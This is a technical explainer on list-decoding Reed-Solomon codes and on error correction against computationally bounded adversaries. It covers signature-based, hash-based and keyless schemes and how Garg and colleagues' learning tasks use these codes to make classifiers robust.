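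Both rates in the table above are examples. Taking q = 2 gives a rate of 1/4, and q = 3 gives rates of 1/9 and 4/9. For these codes, the list length stops being polynomial almost exactly at the Johnson radius.

A small case shows where the extra codewords come from. In the field of 16 elements, the trace Tr(x) = x + x² + x⁴ + x⁸ is zero at exactly eight elements. For each of the 15 nonzero field elements c, the polynomial Tr(cx)/c⁸ is also zero at eight elements, and it has the form

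x⁸ + (terms of degree at most 4).

So the string of values of x⁸ agrees in eight of its 16 positions with each of 15 different polynomials of degree at most 4. Here k = 5, so the required agreement √(n(k − 1)) is exactly 8, where the bound on list size stops applying. The same construction gives lists of about n entries in larger fields of characteristic 2, and a more elaborate version gives the super-polynomial lists.

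Prime fields avoid this obstacle, but their lists can still grow with the length of the code. Alrabiah and colleagues describe codes of length p and rate about 1/3, for infinitely many primes p, with a string that has at least p codewords at distance (p + 1)/2. That distance is about 50 per cent of the code's length, which is above the Johnson radius of about 42 per cent but well below the capacity of about 67 per cent. This disproved a conjecture that prime-field lists below capacity are always bounded by a constant.

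### Choosing the evaluation points

In small characteristic, a designer can still avoid the long lists by choosing the evaluation points carefully. *Deterministic Constructions of Reed–Solomon Codes Beyond the Johnson Bound* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing them without randomness. The resulting codes handle a fraction 1 − ε of errors at a rate of at least a constant times ε/(1 + log(1/ε)). At the Johnson radius, handling the same fraction of errors would require a rate of about ε², which is much lower when ε is small. The paper's theorem bounds the list size but does not provide a decoding algorithm.

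According to Chatterjee and colleagues, a companion paper by Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami constructs points that reach capacity over much smaller fields, with the best possible order of list length and a deterministic decoder. Another option is to drop some of the messages. *Explicit Subspace Evasive Sets via Subspace Designs* (2026) constructs Reed-Solomon codes reduced in this way over extension fields of any characteristic.

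In the table, "polynomial" applies when the rate and the gap to the limit are fixed. A quasi-polynomial grows like n raised to a power of log n, which is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

| Codes | Errors handled | Field size q | List size | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation points, prime field | up to a fixed gap below 1 − R | at least a constant times n | polynomial in q | decoding: polynomial in q | Brakensiek and colleagues |
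| Any evaluation points, prime field | same | at least n | polynomial in n | decoding: polynomial in q | Jeronimo |
| Any evaluation points, characteristic above k | same | at least n | at most polynomial in q | decoding: polynomial in q | Harsha and colleagues |
| Specially chosen points | 1 − R − η | polynomial in n | order (1 − R)/η | construction: polynomial in n; deterministic decoder | Companion paper by Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami |
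| Specially chosen points, low rate | 1 − ε | nk raised to a quasi-polynomial power | order 1/ε | construction: quasi-polynomial; no decoder in the theorem | Chatterjee and colleagues |

### What a larger radius would change for the defence

A corruption budget of half the codeword is within the Johnson radius only when the code's rate R is below 1/4, but it is within list-decoding capacity whenever R is below 1/2. Garg and colleagues require R < 1/4 because the attack in their lower bound changes half of the codeword and has to fit within the budget.

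Decoding closer to capacity would let the data source use less redundancy against the same adversary. Suppose the label and signature together take 100 symbols and the adversary can change 200. Unique decoding needs a codeword of 500 symbols, decoding to the Johnson radius needs 400, and decoding close to capacity needs slightly more than 300.

The saving applies only to that part of the input. The verification key has its own codeword, which the classifier decodes uniquely, and the adversary can use its whole corruption budget on that codeword. The key's codeword must therefore be more than twice as long as the budget, or over 400 symbols in this example. The 2022 task protects three other strings in the same way, for use in its lower bound.

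With four such codewords, the adversary's budget, meaning the largest share of the whole input it may change, is always less than an eighth, however good the list decoder is. At a rate of 1/9, going from the Johnson radius to capacity would raise the budget from about 10.5 to 11 per cent. In a simpler version with only the key and the signed label, it would rise from about 29 to 32 per cent. For inputs built this way, unique decoding of the key limits the budget more than the list-decoding radius does.

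The new decoders also do not fit the 2022 task as Garg and colleagues defined it. The task's symbols come from a field of 2^ℓ elements, where ℓ is proportional to log λ. That field can easily be large enough, but it has characteristic 2, which the September algorithms exclude. Alrabiah and colleagues found limits that apply to some codes the task permits. With q = 4, for example, they give codes of rate 1/16 whose lists become super-polynomial in size just past the Johnson radius of 75 per cent. The original proof is unaffected because it allows corruption only up to that radius.

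Judging from the theorems, a prime field of similar size would probably solve the problem, but none of these papers proves this for the learning task. The proof that the learner withstands a bounded adversary relies on list decoding, unique decoding and unforgeable signatures, none of which requires characteristic 2. With such a field, the budget could rise to just below (1 − R)n, as long as the data source also lengthened the other codewords. For a fixed rate and gap, the learner would still run in polynomial time.

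By similar inference, a designer could keep characteristic 2 and use the specially chosen points from the companion paper, since each symbol from a field of size polynomial in n still needs only on the order of log λ bits. Folded codes would also work if the budget were measured in folded symbols. The codes of Chatterjee and colleagues would not work, because a single symbol could need more than polynomially many bits.

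In all the workable versions the list has polynomial length, and each additional entry costs the learner one more signature check.

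## How can a receiver tell which entry on the list is the original?

Distance alone cannot settle the choice. Signatures can, as long as the adversary's computing power is limited.

### A channel with limited computing power

Coding theorists call whatever corrupts a codeword the channel. Claude Shannon's channel changes symbols at random. Richard Hamming's can change only a set number of symbols, but it makes the worst possible changes and has unlimited computing time. In 1994 Richard Lipton proposed a channel between the two, the bounded adversary, which makes the worst changes that can be found in polynomial time.

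Micali, Peikert and colleagues argue in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise* (2005) that Lipton's model covers every real source of errors, because they expect efficient computation to be able to imitate natural processes. If a process regularly caused wrong decoding, anyone could use it to break the cryptography behind the code.

Earlier schemes in this model made little use of the limit on the adversary's computation. The sender and receiver had to share a secret, and if it was long enough, the schemes also worked against unbounded adversaries. Micali and colleagues removed the need for a shared secret. Only the sender has a secret, the signing key. The receiver has the public verification key, and the adversary may know everything the receiver knows.

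### Why the signature belongs in the same codeword

An adversary can overwrite a signature sent beside the message. Encoding the signature in its own codeword protects it, but Micali and colleagues report that this brings no overall improvement, even with list-decodable codes for both the message and the signature.

Encoding the message and its signature separately takes more symbols than unique decoding. If the message has k symbols, the signature has s, and the adversary can change b symbols, all b changes may fall in either codeword, so each must survive b changes. Even at list-decoding capacity, that takes about k + b symbols for the message and s + b for the signature, or k + s + 2b in total. A Reed-Solomon code with unique decoding protects the message against b errors with only k + 2b symbols and no signature.

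If the sender encodes the message and signature together, the adversary has only one codeword to attack, and about k + s + b symbols are enough near capacity. For a message of k = 50 symbols, a signature of s = 50 symbols and a corruption budget of b = 200, separate codewords need about 500 symbols, unique decoding without a signature needs 450, and a joint codeword needs slightly more than 300.

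The full method has four steps:

1. The sender appends the current value t of a counter to the message m and signs the pair, which gives a signature σ.
2. The sender encodes (m, t, σ) as one codeword and increases the counter by one.
3. The receiver list-decodes the received string and discards every entry whose signature fails verification.
4. From the remaining entries, the receiver outputs the message with the highest counter value. If two different messages share that value, it reports a failure.

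Micali and colleagues give the signature and the counter √k symbols each, out of the k that the code carries. For k = 10,000 that is 200 symbols in total, or 2 per cent. This share shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the scheme keeps the rate of the underlying code. *Cryptographic Error Correction* (Peikert, 2006) describes giving the signature a fixed share of the message length instead, which lowers the rate somewhat but makes forgery harder.

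### Old messages with genuine signatures

The counter is needed because a wrong entry can have a genuine signature. In the six-symbol code modulo 7, the received string 1,2,3,5,6,0 was three changes away from the codewords of both (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose each message included a signature, and the sender had signed and sent (1, 1) the day before. An adversary could now change three symbols of the codeword for (0, 1) so that both messages appeared on the list, and both would pass verification.

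Unforgeability does not rule out an older message on the list, because the sender signed both it and the current one. The older message has a lower counter value, so the receiver rejects it.

A timestamp works as well as a counter, and the sender's clock does not have to match anyone else's. The receiver keeps no record of earlier messages. In Peikert's version of the model, the adversary may also drop messages without the receiver noticing, but this does not affect the decoding of later ones.

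The guarantee fails if the adversary can corrupt a codeword after seeing a later one, as Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev (2020) point out in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*. Suppose a sender stores one signed file in January and another in March. In April, an adversary can alter the January codeword until the March file appears on its list, and the receiver will choose the March file because it is newer.

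The 2022 learning task needs no counter, because a signature copied from another input fails verification under the key in this one.

### Turning a successful attack into a forgery

Micali and colleagues prove that the method works by showing how to turn any bounded adversary that defeats the receiver into a forger. Their proof requires a stronger kind of unforgeability than the 2022 task does, because the adversary in their model chooses what the sender transmits. The forger must be unable to sign a new message even after requesting signatures on as many messages as it likes, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. Signature schemes of this strength also exist if one-way functions do.

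Suppose an adversary A makes the receiver fail with probability 1 in 100 over many messages. The forger F has the verification key and can request signatures, but does not have the signing key. F runs A as a subroutine and simulates both the sender and the receiver.

When A asks for a message m, F requests a signature on (m, t), encodes the result and hands the codeword to A. A returns a corrupted string, which F list-decodes. F then looks for an entry (m′, t′, σ′) that passes verification and has either

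- t′ > t, or
- t′ = t and m′ ≠ m.

If it finds one, it outputs that entry as a forgery. Otherwise it increases t and goes on to A's next message.

Such an entry exists whenever the receiver fails. A stays within its budget, so the original (m, t, σ) is on the list and passes verification. The highest counter value among the passing entries is therefore at least t. If it is above t, the entry has a counter value that F has not yet used. If it equals t and the receiver still fails, a passing entry must combine t with a message other than m. F never requested a signature for either kind of entry, so it has a forgery.

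F therefore succeeds at least as often as A. If forging has only a negligible chance of success, so does causing a wrong decoding.

F must also run in polynomial time. Peikert counts all of A's work plus, for each message, at most one signature request, one list decoding and one verification per list entry. For 1,000 messages and lists of 25 entries, that is up to 25,000 verifications. With exponentially long lists, F would be too slow to count as a forger, so both the proof and the receiver need short lists. But A can run for any polynomial amount of time, even if that is far longer than the receiver takes.

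Peikert suggests trying unique decoding first, which sometimes lets the receiver skip the signatures. Let d be the code's minimum distance and b the adversary's budget. If unique decoding finds a codeword fewer than d − b changes from the received string, that codeword must be the original. The original is at most b changes from the received string, so the two codewords are fewer than d changes apart, which is impossible unless they are the same. For a Reed-Solomon code of rate 1/4 with a budget of half the codeword, this shortcut works when up to about a quarter of the symbols have been changed. Near capacity, b is almost as large as d, so the shortcut hardly ever applies.

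### How many errors the receiver can correct

The proof uses the list decoder as a black box, so the receiver can recover the one correct message despite as many errors as the list decoder can handle.

Against an unbounded adversary, unique decoding of a binary code can correct errors in at most a quarter of the bits, unless codewords are exponentially longer than messages. Micali and colleagues correct errors in a fraction 1/2 − γ of the bits, for any constant γ above zero. No method can correct errors in half the bits, because random noise at that level leaves no information. Correcting this many errors requires a low rate, which is proportional to γ⁴ for the best of the codes they cite. Raising the fraction of errors corrected from 40 to 45 per cent halves γ and so makes the codeword about 16 times as long.

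For large alphabets, the 2005 paper reaches an error fraction of 1 − √R with the Guruswami–Sudan decoder. A year later, Peikert's thesis raised this to 1 − R by substituting folded Reed-Solomon codes, and the journal version, *Optimal error correction for computationally bounded noise* (2010), gives the same figure. No higher fraction is possible, because a bounded adversary can imitate random noise, for which 1 − R is already the limit. The substitution did not require changing the cryptography, so the 2026 decoders for ordinary Reed-Solomon codes would also reach 1 − R.

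These figures assume that the receiver starts with an error-free copy of the verification key, which it does not have in the 2022 task.

Peikert also mentions a related scheme by Lysyanskaya, Tamassia and Triandopoulos for authenticating data packets sent to many receivers. It combines Reed-Solomon list decoding with signatures, but encodes only the packets' hashes. This is enough because the receivers need to authenticate only the packets that arrive.

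### Doing without a signing key

A secret key and a counter can be hard to manage. Servers that send messages under one key must share a counter, and anyone who obtains the key can defeat the code. Grossman and colleagues cite Wi-Fi and mobile networks as settings with many senders. They wanted a code that anyone could use, with no set-up beyond a public random string, or seed.

A code without a secret key can correct fewer errors than one with a key, because anyone can encode. The adversary can encode a different message and copy half of the resulting symbols over the original codeword, so the decoder cannot tell which message is the original. Keyless codes can therefore correct errors only in less than half the symbols, or less than a quarter for binary codes. Micali and colleagues had already proved that correcting more requires a secret key and a sender that keeps state.

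Below the ceiling, the receiver does not need to stop the adversary from making valid codewords. It is enough if nobody can find two valid codewords that are close together. Grossman and colleagues call this property pseudodistance. Their encoder computes a short hash h(m) of the message, scrambles the pair (m, h(m)) with a public permutation π, and encodes the result with a list-decodable code C:

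Enc(m) = C(π(m, h(m))).

The receiver list-decodes, undoes the permutation and discards every entry whose second part is not the hash of its first. It then outputs the remaining message whose codeword is closest to the received string. If a wrong message were at least as close as the original, their codewords would be closer to each other than the pseudodistance. Decoding would then have found such a pair, which is supposed to be infeasible.

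A useful code needs a list decoder as well as pseudodistance, because the decoder lets the receiver recover the message. Grossman and colleagues give the example of a code that is a well-disguised random permutation of all n-bit strings. Nobody can find two messages with close codewords, but the receiver cannot correct even one error because every string is a codeword.

For large alphabets, the code can have any rate R between 0 and 1 and correct any fraction of errors below both 1 − R and 1/2. At rate 1/2 it corrects almost 50 per cent errors, nearly twice the unique-decoding limit. The weak point is the hash function, which must make it infeasible for an adversary who can compute it to find two messages whose hashes place their codewords close together. Grossman and colleagues prove this for a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns an independent random value for every input.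 If a random value completes a bad pair with probability at most p, an adversary that makes T queries succeeds with probability at most pT², because it can form at most T² pairs. Nobody had shown that a real hash function meets the requirement under a standard assumption.

### A hash in every symbol

Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors*, replaced this hash function with standard ones and removed the shared seed. The encoder picks a random string r, which selects a hash function h_r from a family, and sends r with the message, so the decoder needs no key or seed in advance.

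The encoder makes two codewords of equal length. The first encodes the message m with a list-decodable code. The second encodes the short pair (r, h_r(m)) with a code redundant enough for unique decoding to correct errors in almost half its symbols. The encoder then joins the codewords position by position, so each transmitted symbol contains one symbol from each. The receiver separates them, recovers r and the hash by unique decoding, list-decodes the message part, and outputs the entry whose hash under h_r matches.

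Separate codewords did not help with signatures because the adversary could make all its changes to one of them. Here both codewords occupy the same positions, so the adversary cannot concentrate its changes on the hash. The second codeword also adds little data, since its symbols are much smaller than those of the first.

An adversary can fool the receiver only by getting a different message with the same hash onto the list, which would be a collision. The receiver rejects an old message on the list because its hash doesn't match the hash of the current one. The code needs neither a signing key nor a counter.

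The same arrangement, in which the two codewords share their positions, could ease the limit that the verification key places on the 2022 task, although Garg and colleagues do not use it. In the simpler version with only a key and a signed label, the corruption budget must stay below a third of the input. With shared positions, the budget could in principle approach half the symbols for rates up to 1/4.

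Silbak and Wichs describe two variants:

- **Randomised codes** draw a fresh r for every message, after the adversary has fixed the message. They need only a kind of hash function that exists if one-way functions do.
- **Self-seeded codes** fix r once and make it public, so the adversary can choose the message with r in view. They need collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash.

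Both correct any fraction ρ of errors below 1/2 at a rate just under 1 − ρ. The same decoder can also detect when there are too many errors to correct. At a rate of about 0.9, it corrects errors in up to 10 per cent of the codeword. When up to about 90 per cent is corrupted, it returns either the right message or a failure symbol, except with negligible probability.

The alphabet has a constant size, but the constant is huge. For a rate within 0.1 of the limit, the settings in the proof make each symbol more than 100 million bits long. The budget therefore has to be counted in whole symbols, as with folded codes.

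### Binary codes

A single bit has no room for a second symbol, so this construction does not carry over to binary codes. Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, go back to a public seed that the encoder and decoder share. The seed selects the hash function h, and the codeword is

c = mB + h(m)G,

where B and G are fixed matrices of bits and the arithmetic is modulo 2. The receiver list-decodes c into pairs (m, y) and keeps a pair for which y = h(m).

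Suppose the adversary changes at most a fraction p of the bits and a second message m′ also passes this test. Both codewords differ from the received string in at most a fraction p of positions, so they differ from each other in at most 2p. Rearranging the two formulas shows that h(m′)G is within 2p of

(m − m′)B + h(m)G.

The matrix G generates a code that is list-decodable from a fraction 2p of errors, so h(m′) must be on a short list that anyone can compute from m, m′ and h(m). Silbak and Wichs build a hash function for which no bounded adversary can find an m′ whose hash is on that list. Their proof assumes that it is hard to solve linear equations whose results contain small random errors, a problem called learning with errors. Binary list decoding works for error fractions below 1/2, so 2p can be almost 1/2 and p almost 1/4.

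The rate matches that of the best known efficient list-decodable binary codes, and is about 0.037 near p = 1/4. At that point, unique decoding against an unbounded adversary has a rate of about zero, and the upper limit set by random noise is 0.188.

This result has selective security, where the adversary must choose the message before seeing the seed. That would be enough to protect labels if the inputs came from a source that the adversary did not control and that ignored the seed. For adaptive security, where the adversary chooses the message after seeing the seed, Silbak and Wichs had to rely on a new conjecture about a particular hash function, and their code reached the same rate only up to an error fraction somewhere between 5 and 10 per cent.

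Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2025) closed this gap later the same year in *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions*. Their codes have adaptive security for every error fraction below 1/4, again at the rate of the best known list-decodable codes. The proof works under any of several standard assumptions, including learning with errors and the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption.

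| Scheme | Set-up | Errors corrected, large alphabet | Errors corrected, binary | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micali and colleagues | sender's key pair and counter | up to 1 − R | below 1/2 | one-way functions |
| Grossman and colleagues | public seed | below 1 − R and 1/2 | small fractions | hash function modelled as a random oracle |
| Silbak and Wichs, randomised | none | below 1 − R and 1/2 | – | one-way functions |
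| Silbak and Wichs, self-seeded | none | below 1 − R and 1/2 | – | collision-resistant hashing |
| Silbak and Wichs, selective | public seed | – | below 1/4 | learning with errors |
| Lu and colleagues | public seed | – | below 1/4 | any of several standard assumptions |

### The hardness these codes require

Every scheme in the table relies on an unproven assumption, and Silbak and Wichs show that keyless codes cannot avoid this. In their large-alphabet paper, they prove that a randomised code can correct noticeably more than a fraction (1 − R)/2 of errors, the unique-decoding limit, only if one-way functions exist. A self-seeded code or a code with a public seed can do so only if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

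The proof for seeded codes builds the hash function out of the code. Suppose a code of rate 1/2 corrects errors in 30 per cent of positions, above the 25 per cent limit for unique decoding. The hash of a message consists of the symbols in a fixed 40 per cent of its codeword's positions. The message is half as long as the codeword, so the hash is shorter than the message.

A collision is a pair of messages whose codewords agree in all those positions and so differ in at most 60 per cent of the codeword. Anyone who found one could construct a string halfway between the two codewords, within 30 per cent of each. The decoder can return at most one of the two messages for that string, so an adversary could defeat the code by choosing the other as its message and delivering the halfway string. If the code is secure, collisions must therefore be infeasible to find.

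This argument fails for randomised codes because the adversary must choose its message before the encoder draws r. Silbak and Wichs instead suppose that one-way functions do not exist. Impagliazzo and Luby proved that, under this assumption, an efficient algorithm can take the output of any efficient function and sample almost uniformly from the inputs that produce it.

The adversary applies this to the function that takes a message and r to the symbols in the chosen positions. It picks a random message m, receives the codeword and samples another pair (m′, r′) that gives the same symbols in those positions. These symbols hold too little information to determine the message, so m′ differs from m with probability at least about one half. The adversary encodes m′ with r′ and copies the symbols from a random half of the remaining positions into the original codeword. The result is about equally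 likely to have come from either message, so the decoder is almost as likely to output m′ as m. The code therefore fails, so a secure code can exist only if one-way functions exist.

Randomised codes and signatures therefore rest on the same assumption. A fixed public seed seems to require a stronger assumption, since nobody knows how to build collision-resistant hash functions from one-way functions alone. A code without any randomness gains nothing from limiting the adversary's computation, at least in the usual model where the adversary's program may contain fixed advice for each input length. That advice could include a message and an error pattern that defeat the decoder. In the 2022 task, the fresh key pair in each input provides the necessary randomness.

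## How does a learner use the list to output the correct label?

In the scheme of Micali and colleagues, the sender signs a message and then encodes it, and the receiver already has an error-free copy of the verification key. A classifier has only the input, and the adversary may have altered any part of it, including the key. Garg and colleagues designed two tasks to deal with this problem in 2019 and a third in 2022. Every input in all three tasks contains its own verification key, encoded with an error-correcting code, but only the 2022 task uses list decoding.

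### A signature check around an existing classifier

The first 2019 task starts from any classification problem with d-bit inputs x, and any classifier h for it that is wrong with probability α when nobody interferes. For each x, the data source generates a fresh key pair, signs x and releases

(x, σ, [vk]).

Here σ is the signature, vk is the verification key, and square brackets mark a codeword meant for unique decoding. The label is still the label of x. The new classifier decodes the key and uses it to verify σ. If σ is valid, the classifier outputs h(x). Otherwise, it rejects the input.

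Suppose the key's codeword has n bits and its decoder can correct a fraction e of wrong bits. Garg and colleagues prove two bounds, in their Theorem 8:

- A polynomial-time adversary that changes at most en bits causes a wrong label with probability at most α, plus a negligible amount.
- If an adversary can make h wrong with probability β by changing b bits of x, then an unbounded adversary can make the new classifier wrong with at least that probability by changing b + ℓ bits, where ℓ is the length of a signature.

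For the first bound, the decoder still recovers vk after en changes. If the adversary leaves x alone, the classifier either rejects or outputs h(x), which is wrong with probability α. If it changes x to x′, it must forge a signature on x′. For the second bound, the unbounded adversary finds a harmful x′, tries signatures until one passes, and overwrites the old signature with it.

A classifier might mislabel 5 per cent of ordinary inputs, but 90 per cent once an adversary has changed three well-chosen bits. With the signature check, a bounded adversary can't push the error noticeably above 5 per cent, but an unbounded one can still raise it to 90 per cent by changing 3 + ℓ bits.

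Garg and colleagues choose short signatures, with ℓ growing only as a power of log n. This widens the gap between the two adversaries by reducing the number of changes the unbounded one needs, but it doesn't strengthen the defence. It also requires the stronger assumption that some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert. Because d stays fixed as n grows, a bounded adversary can overwrite all of x and σ when n is large, but it still can't make a wrong label pass the check.

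In the security game, a rejection caused by the adversary counts as a success for the classifier, but rejecting an unaltered input counts as an error. A classifier therefore cannot do well by rejecting everything.

Theorem 8 concerns only one classifier, so another classifier for the same problem might withstand unbounded adversaries as well as bounded ones. Garg and colleagues rule this out for efficient learners by starting from a harder problem. Bubeck and colleagues, and Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan, had already used cryptographic assumptions to construct problems that no polynomial-time learner can learn robustly. When the signature check is added to such a problem, every polynomial-time learner still fails almost always against an unbounded adversary, but there is a classifier that withstands bounded adversaries.

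### Always answering, by repeating the signature

The second 2019 task has no rejection symbol. Its inputs have the form

([x], σ, σ, …, σ, [vk]),

with n copies of the same string σ. The label is 1 or 0 with equal probability. For label 1, σ is a genuine signature on x, and for label 0 it is a random string that fails verification. The classifier decodes x and vk, checks all n copies, and outputs 1 if at least one passes.

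Under Theorem 14, this classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs and has negligible risk against a bounded adversary that changes up to en bits. Against an unbounded adversary that changes only ℓ bits, its risk is at least 1/2.

An adversary must change at least n bits to spoil all n copies of a genuine signature, more than its budget of en allows. To turn a 0 into a 1, a bounded adversary would have to forge a signature with only the verification key and no example signatures. An unbounded adversary can forge one and write it over one copy, changing at most ℓ bits. This works on every input with label 0, which is half of all inputs.

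So a classifier can always answer under attack without list decoding. But repetition has two drawbacks. The label is now a property of the signature, so the method no longer works for an arbitrary classification problem. The inputs also become very long, at 2n + nℓ bits, and the adversary may change only en of them, a share of e/(ℓ + 2). With 128-bit signatures and a code that corrects an error rate of 10 per cent, that share is less than 0.08 per cent.

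### The 2022 task

Garg and colleagues build the 2022 task from the simplest case of the signature check, in which the signed message is the label itself, a random bit b. The input is then [vk], b and a signature on b. An adversary can overwrite both b and the signature, so the classifier cannot recover the label and can only reject. To fix this, they spread the label and its signature over a codeword that the adversary cannot erase within its corruption limit.

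MIT's course notes *Digital Signatures* (2023) describe a scheme for signing a single bit, built from any one-way function g. The signer picks two random strings a₀ and a₁ as the signing key and publishes g(a₀) and g(a₁) as the verification key. The signature on the bit b is the string a_b. Anyone can verify a signature σ on b by computing g(σ) and comparing it with the published value for b. Someone who has seen only a₀ can sign the bit 1 only by finding a string that g maps to g(a₁), which means inverting g.

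Suppose the strings and the outputs of g are 128 bits each, and a symbol is one byte, an element of the field with 256 elements. A label and its signature then take 129 bits, which fit into k = 17 symbols. The task requires a Reed-Solomon code with a rate R below 1/4. A codeword of n = 153 symbols has rate 1/9, so the adversary can corrupt up to (1 − √R)n = 102 symbols anywhere in the input.

The full input, which Garg and colleagues define in Construction 27, has five parts. Suppose also that the seed u has 32 bits.

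| Part | Message | Message length | Codeword length | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | random bits u | 4 | 210 | unique |
| Selector | n random bits v | 20 | 226 | unique |
| Verification key | vk | 32 | 238 | unique |
| Signed label | b and its signature | 17 | 153 | list |
| Masked copy | b plus a mask bit, modulo 2 | 1 | 207 | unique |

The construction requires each of the four uniquely decoded parts to correct more errors than the adversary's budget allows, so each can correct 103 errors and is 206 symbols longer than its message. The whole input has 1,034 symbols, and the adversary may change just under 10 per cent of them.

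The mask comes from a long string s, which is the same for every input from a given data source. The seed u picks n positions in s, the selector v picks some of those positions, and the mask bit is 1 if an odd number of the bits at the chosen positions are 1. The seed, selector and masked copy matter only when the adversary can forge signatures, and the learner for bounded adversaries ignores them.

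In the general construction, the label and signature must fit into k symbols, even though n may be much smaller than the security parameter λ (for example, n = λ^0.1). An ordinary signature scheme with parameter λ would produce signatures that are too long, so a designer can run it with a smaller parameter, such as a sufficiently small fixed power of λ. Any probability that is negligible in that power is also negligible in λ, so the proof still works.

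### What the learner does

The learner outputs a classifier that handles a possibly altered input as follows:

1. It decodes the key's codeword to recover vk.
2. It list-decodes the signed label's codeword with radius (1 − √R)n, which gives a list of pairs of a label and a signature.
3. It verifies each pair with vk and outputs the label of a pair that passes.

If several pairs pass, it may pick any of them, and if none does, it outputs a random bit.

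In the example, the original codeword still agrees with the received one in at least 153 − 102 = 51 positions. This is above the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm's limit of √(n(k − 1)) ≈ 49.5, so the algorithm can find every codeword with that much agreement, and multiplicity 17 is enough. At this radius the list has at most √(kn) − k + 1 = 35 entries, so checking all of them takes at most 35 evaluations of g.

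Suppose the label is 0 and the adversary guesses a signature σ′ for the label 1. It encodes the pair (1, σ′) and copies 102 symbols of the result over the original codeword. The received string differs from the false codeword in at most 51 positions and from the true one in up to 102. A unique decoder for this code corrects up to 68 errors, so it would return the false pair with no indication that it was wrong. The list decoder returns both pairs. The genuine signature a₀ passes verification and the guess almost certainly fails, so the classifier outputs 0.

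The classifier's program is the same for every string s, so the learner needs no training examples. Under the formal definition, a learner with at most 2ᵖ possible outputs uses p bits of parameters. This learner has only one possible output, so its classifier has no parameters (p = 0). The code for the decoder and the signature check does not count towards p.

The learner has nothing to learn from the data, because the designer of the task has already specified where the label is and how to read it. The set of functions to be learned contains only one function, which decodes the signed label and returns b.

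### Why a bounded adversary fails

Theorem 28, in the full version of the 2022 paper, states that this classifier has negligible risk against every polynomial-time adversary that changes at most (1 − √R)n symbols. The proof has three steps.

The codeword for the key vk can be decoded correctly after more than (1 − √R)n errors, so the classifier recovers the right vk even if the adversary makes all its changes to that codeword.

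The adversary's budget equals the list-decoding radius, so if the adversary stays within budget, the list includes the original pair, b with its genuine signature. This pair passes verification under the recovered key, so at least one pair on the list passes.

The first two steps hold even against unbounded adversaries. Given those steps, the classifier can be wrong only if the list also contains a pair with the label 1 − b that passes verification. Such a pair would be a forgery, and Garg and colleagues show that an adversary A that often causes this would break the signature scheme.

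The forger receives a verification key, a label b and one genuine signature on b. It draws a seed and a selector, computes the masked copy and encodes all the parts to get a complete input with the same distribution as a real one. It can do this because s is a fixed string of polynomial length, which can be built into the forger. It then runs A on the input, decodes the result and verifies every pair, exactly as the classifier would. If a pair with label 1 − b passes, the forger outputs that pair, which contains a valid signature on a message that nobody signed. The forger runs in polynomial time because both A and the list decoder do.

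The forger succeeds whenever A plants a competing valid entry. Unforgeability makes that probability negligible, and the classifier's risk is no larger.

With the one-bit scheme, the same argument shows that A can be used to invert the one-way function g. Suppose A plants a competing valid entry in one input out of 1,000. The inverting algorithm receives a value z = g(a) for a random string a it does not know. It draws a random label b, picks the string a_b itself, and uses z as the published value for the other label. It can sign b, so it can build a complete input and give it to A. Whenever A succeeds, the list contains a signature σ′ on 1 − b with g(σ′) = z, so σ′ inverts g at z. The algorithm therefore also succeeds in one case out of 1,000.

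This reduction does not lower the chance of success, because the data source draws the label at random. In MIT's corresponding proof for m-bit messages, the adversary chooses the message after seeing the verification key. The inverting algorithm must therefore guess in advance which bit the forgery will change and what value that bit will have, which reduces its chance of success by a factor of 2m.

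The argument also works with more than two labels, because a valid pair with any wrong label would still be a forgery. Garg and colleagues note that their results extend to any finite set of outputs.

### Why every input needs fresh keys

Suppose the data source used one key pair for all its inputs. An adversary that wanted to change a label from 0 to 1 could draw more inputs from the source until it got one labelled 1, which takes two draws on average. That input contains a genuine signature on 1. The adversary encodes this label and signature, then copies 77 of the 153 symbols over the codeword it is attacking. Both codewords now agree with the received string in at least 76 positions, well above the 51 needed for decoding, so both label-signature pairs appear on the list and pass verification. A stronger signature scheme would not stop this attack, because the adversary does not forge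 a signature.

The counter that Micali and colleagues add to their messages would not help either, because the adversary can draw later inputs, which have higher counter values, before it alters this one.

Reusing a key is even worse with the one-bit scheme. A signature on 0 reveals a₀ and a signature on 1 reveals a₁, so any two signed inputs with different labels reveal the whole signing key.

Fresh keys stop both attacks, since a copied signature fails under another input's key and no key signs more than one label.

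Garg and colleagues had two other reasons for introducing fresh keys in 2019. With a single key pair, the learner would need the verification key in addition to the examples that the usual definition of learning provides. A designer allowed to supply extra information could supply a robust classifier, which would make the task trivial. A single key pair would also mean that only someone with the signing key could generate examples. With fresh keys, anyone who can generate examples of the original problem can also generate signed ones.

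The proof of Theorem 28 depends on examples being easy to sample, because the adversary A may ask for more of them while it works, and the forger has to supply them. The forger can generate each one itself when every example has a fresh key, but with a shared key it would need more signatures than the one it receives. Easy sampling also makes the security claim testable, because someone who claims to have broken the classifier can prove it by repeatedly winning the game against a polynomial-time challenger.

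### Why the key's codeword is longer than twice the budget

Because every input contains a fresh key, the adversary can also attack the key, by generating its own key pair and trying to replace the key in the input with its own.

Unique decoding can withstand B changes only if the codeword for a κ-symbol key has at least κ + 2B symbols. In the example, this minimum is 32 + 204 = 236 symbols, and the table has 238 because the construction requires slightly more.

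Suppose the key's codeword had only 170 symbols, so its decoder could correct 69 errors. The adversary encodes its own verification key and copies 102 symbols of the result into the input. At most 68 symbols now differ from the adversary's codeword, so the decoder returns the adversary's key. The genuine signature on the label almost certainly fails under that key. Although the adversary has no changes left to plant its own label, the attack still works because the classifier finds no valid pair and outputs a random bit, which is wrong half the time.

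List decoding can make up for a short codeword when recovering the label, but not when recovering the key, because the classifier needs the right key before it can use signatures to tell true labels from false ones. A list of keys could include one that the adversary generated, and the adversary can sign any label with the matching signing key. If it also had enough budget to plant a label signed this way, the classifier would have two keys, each with a correctly signed label, and nothing in the input would show which key came from the data source.

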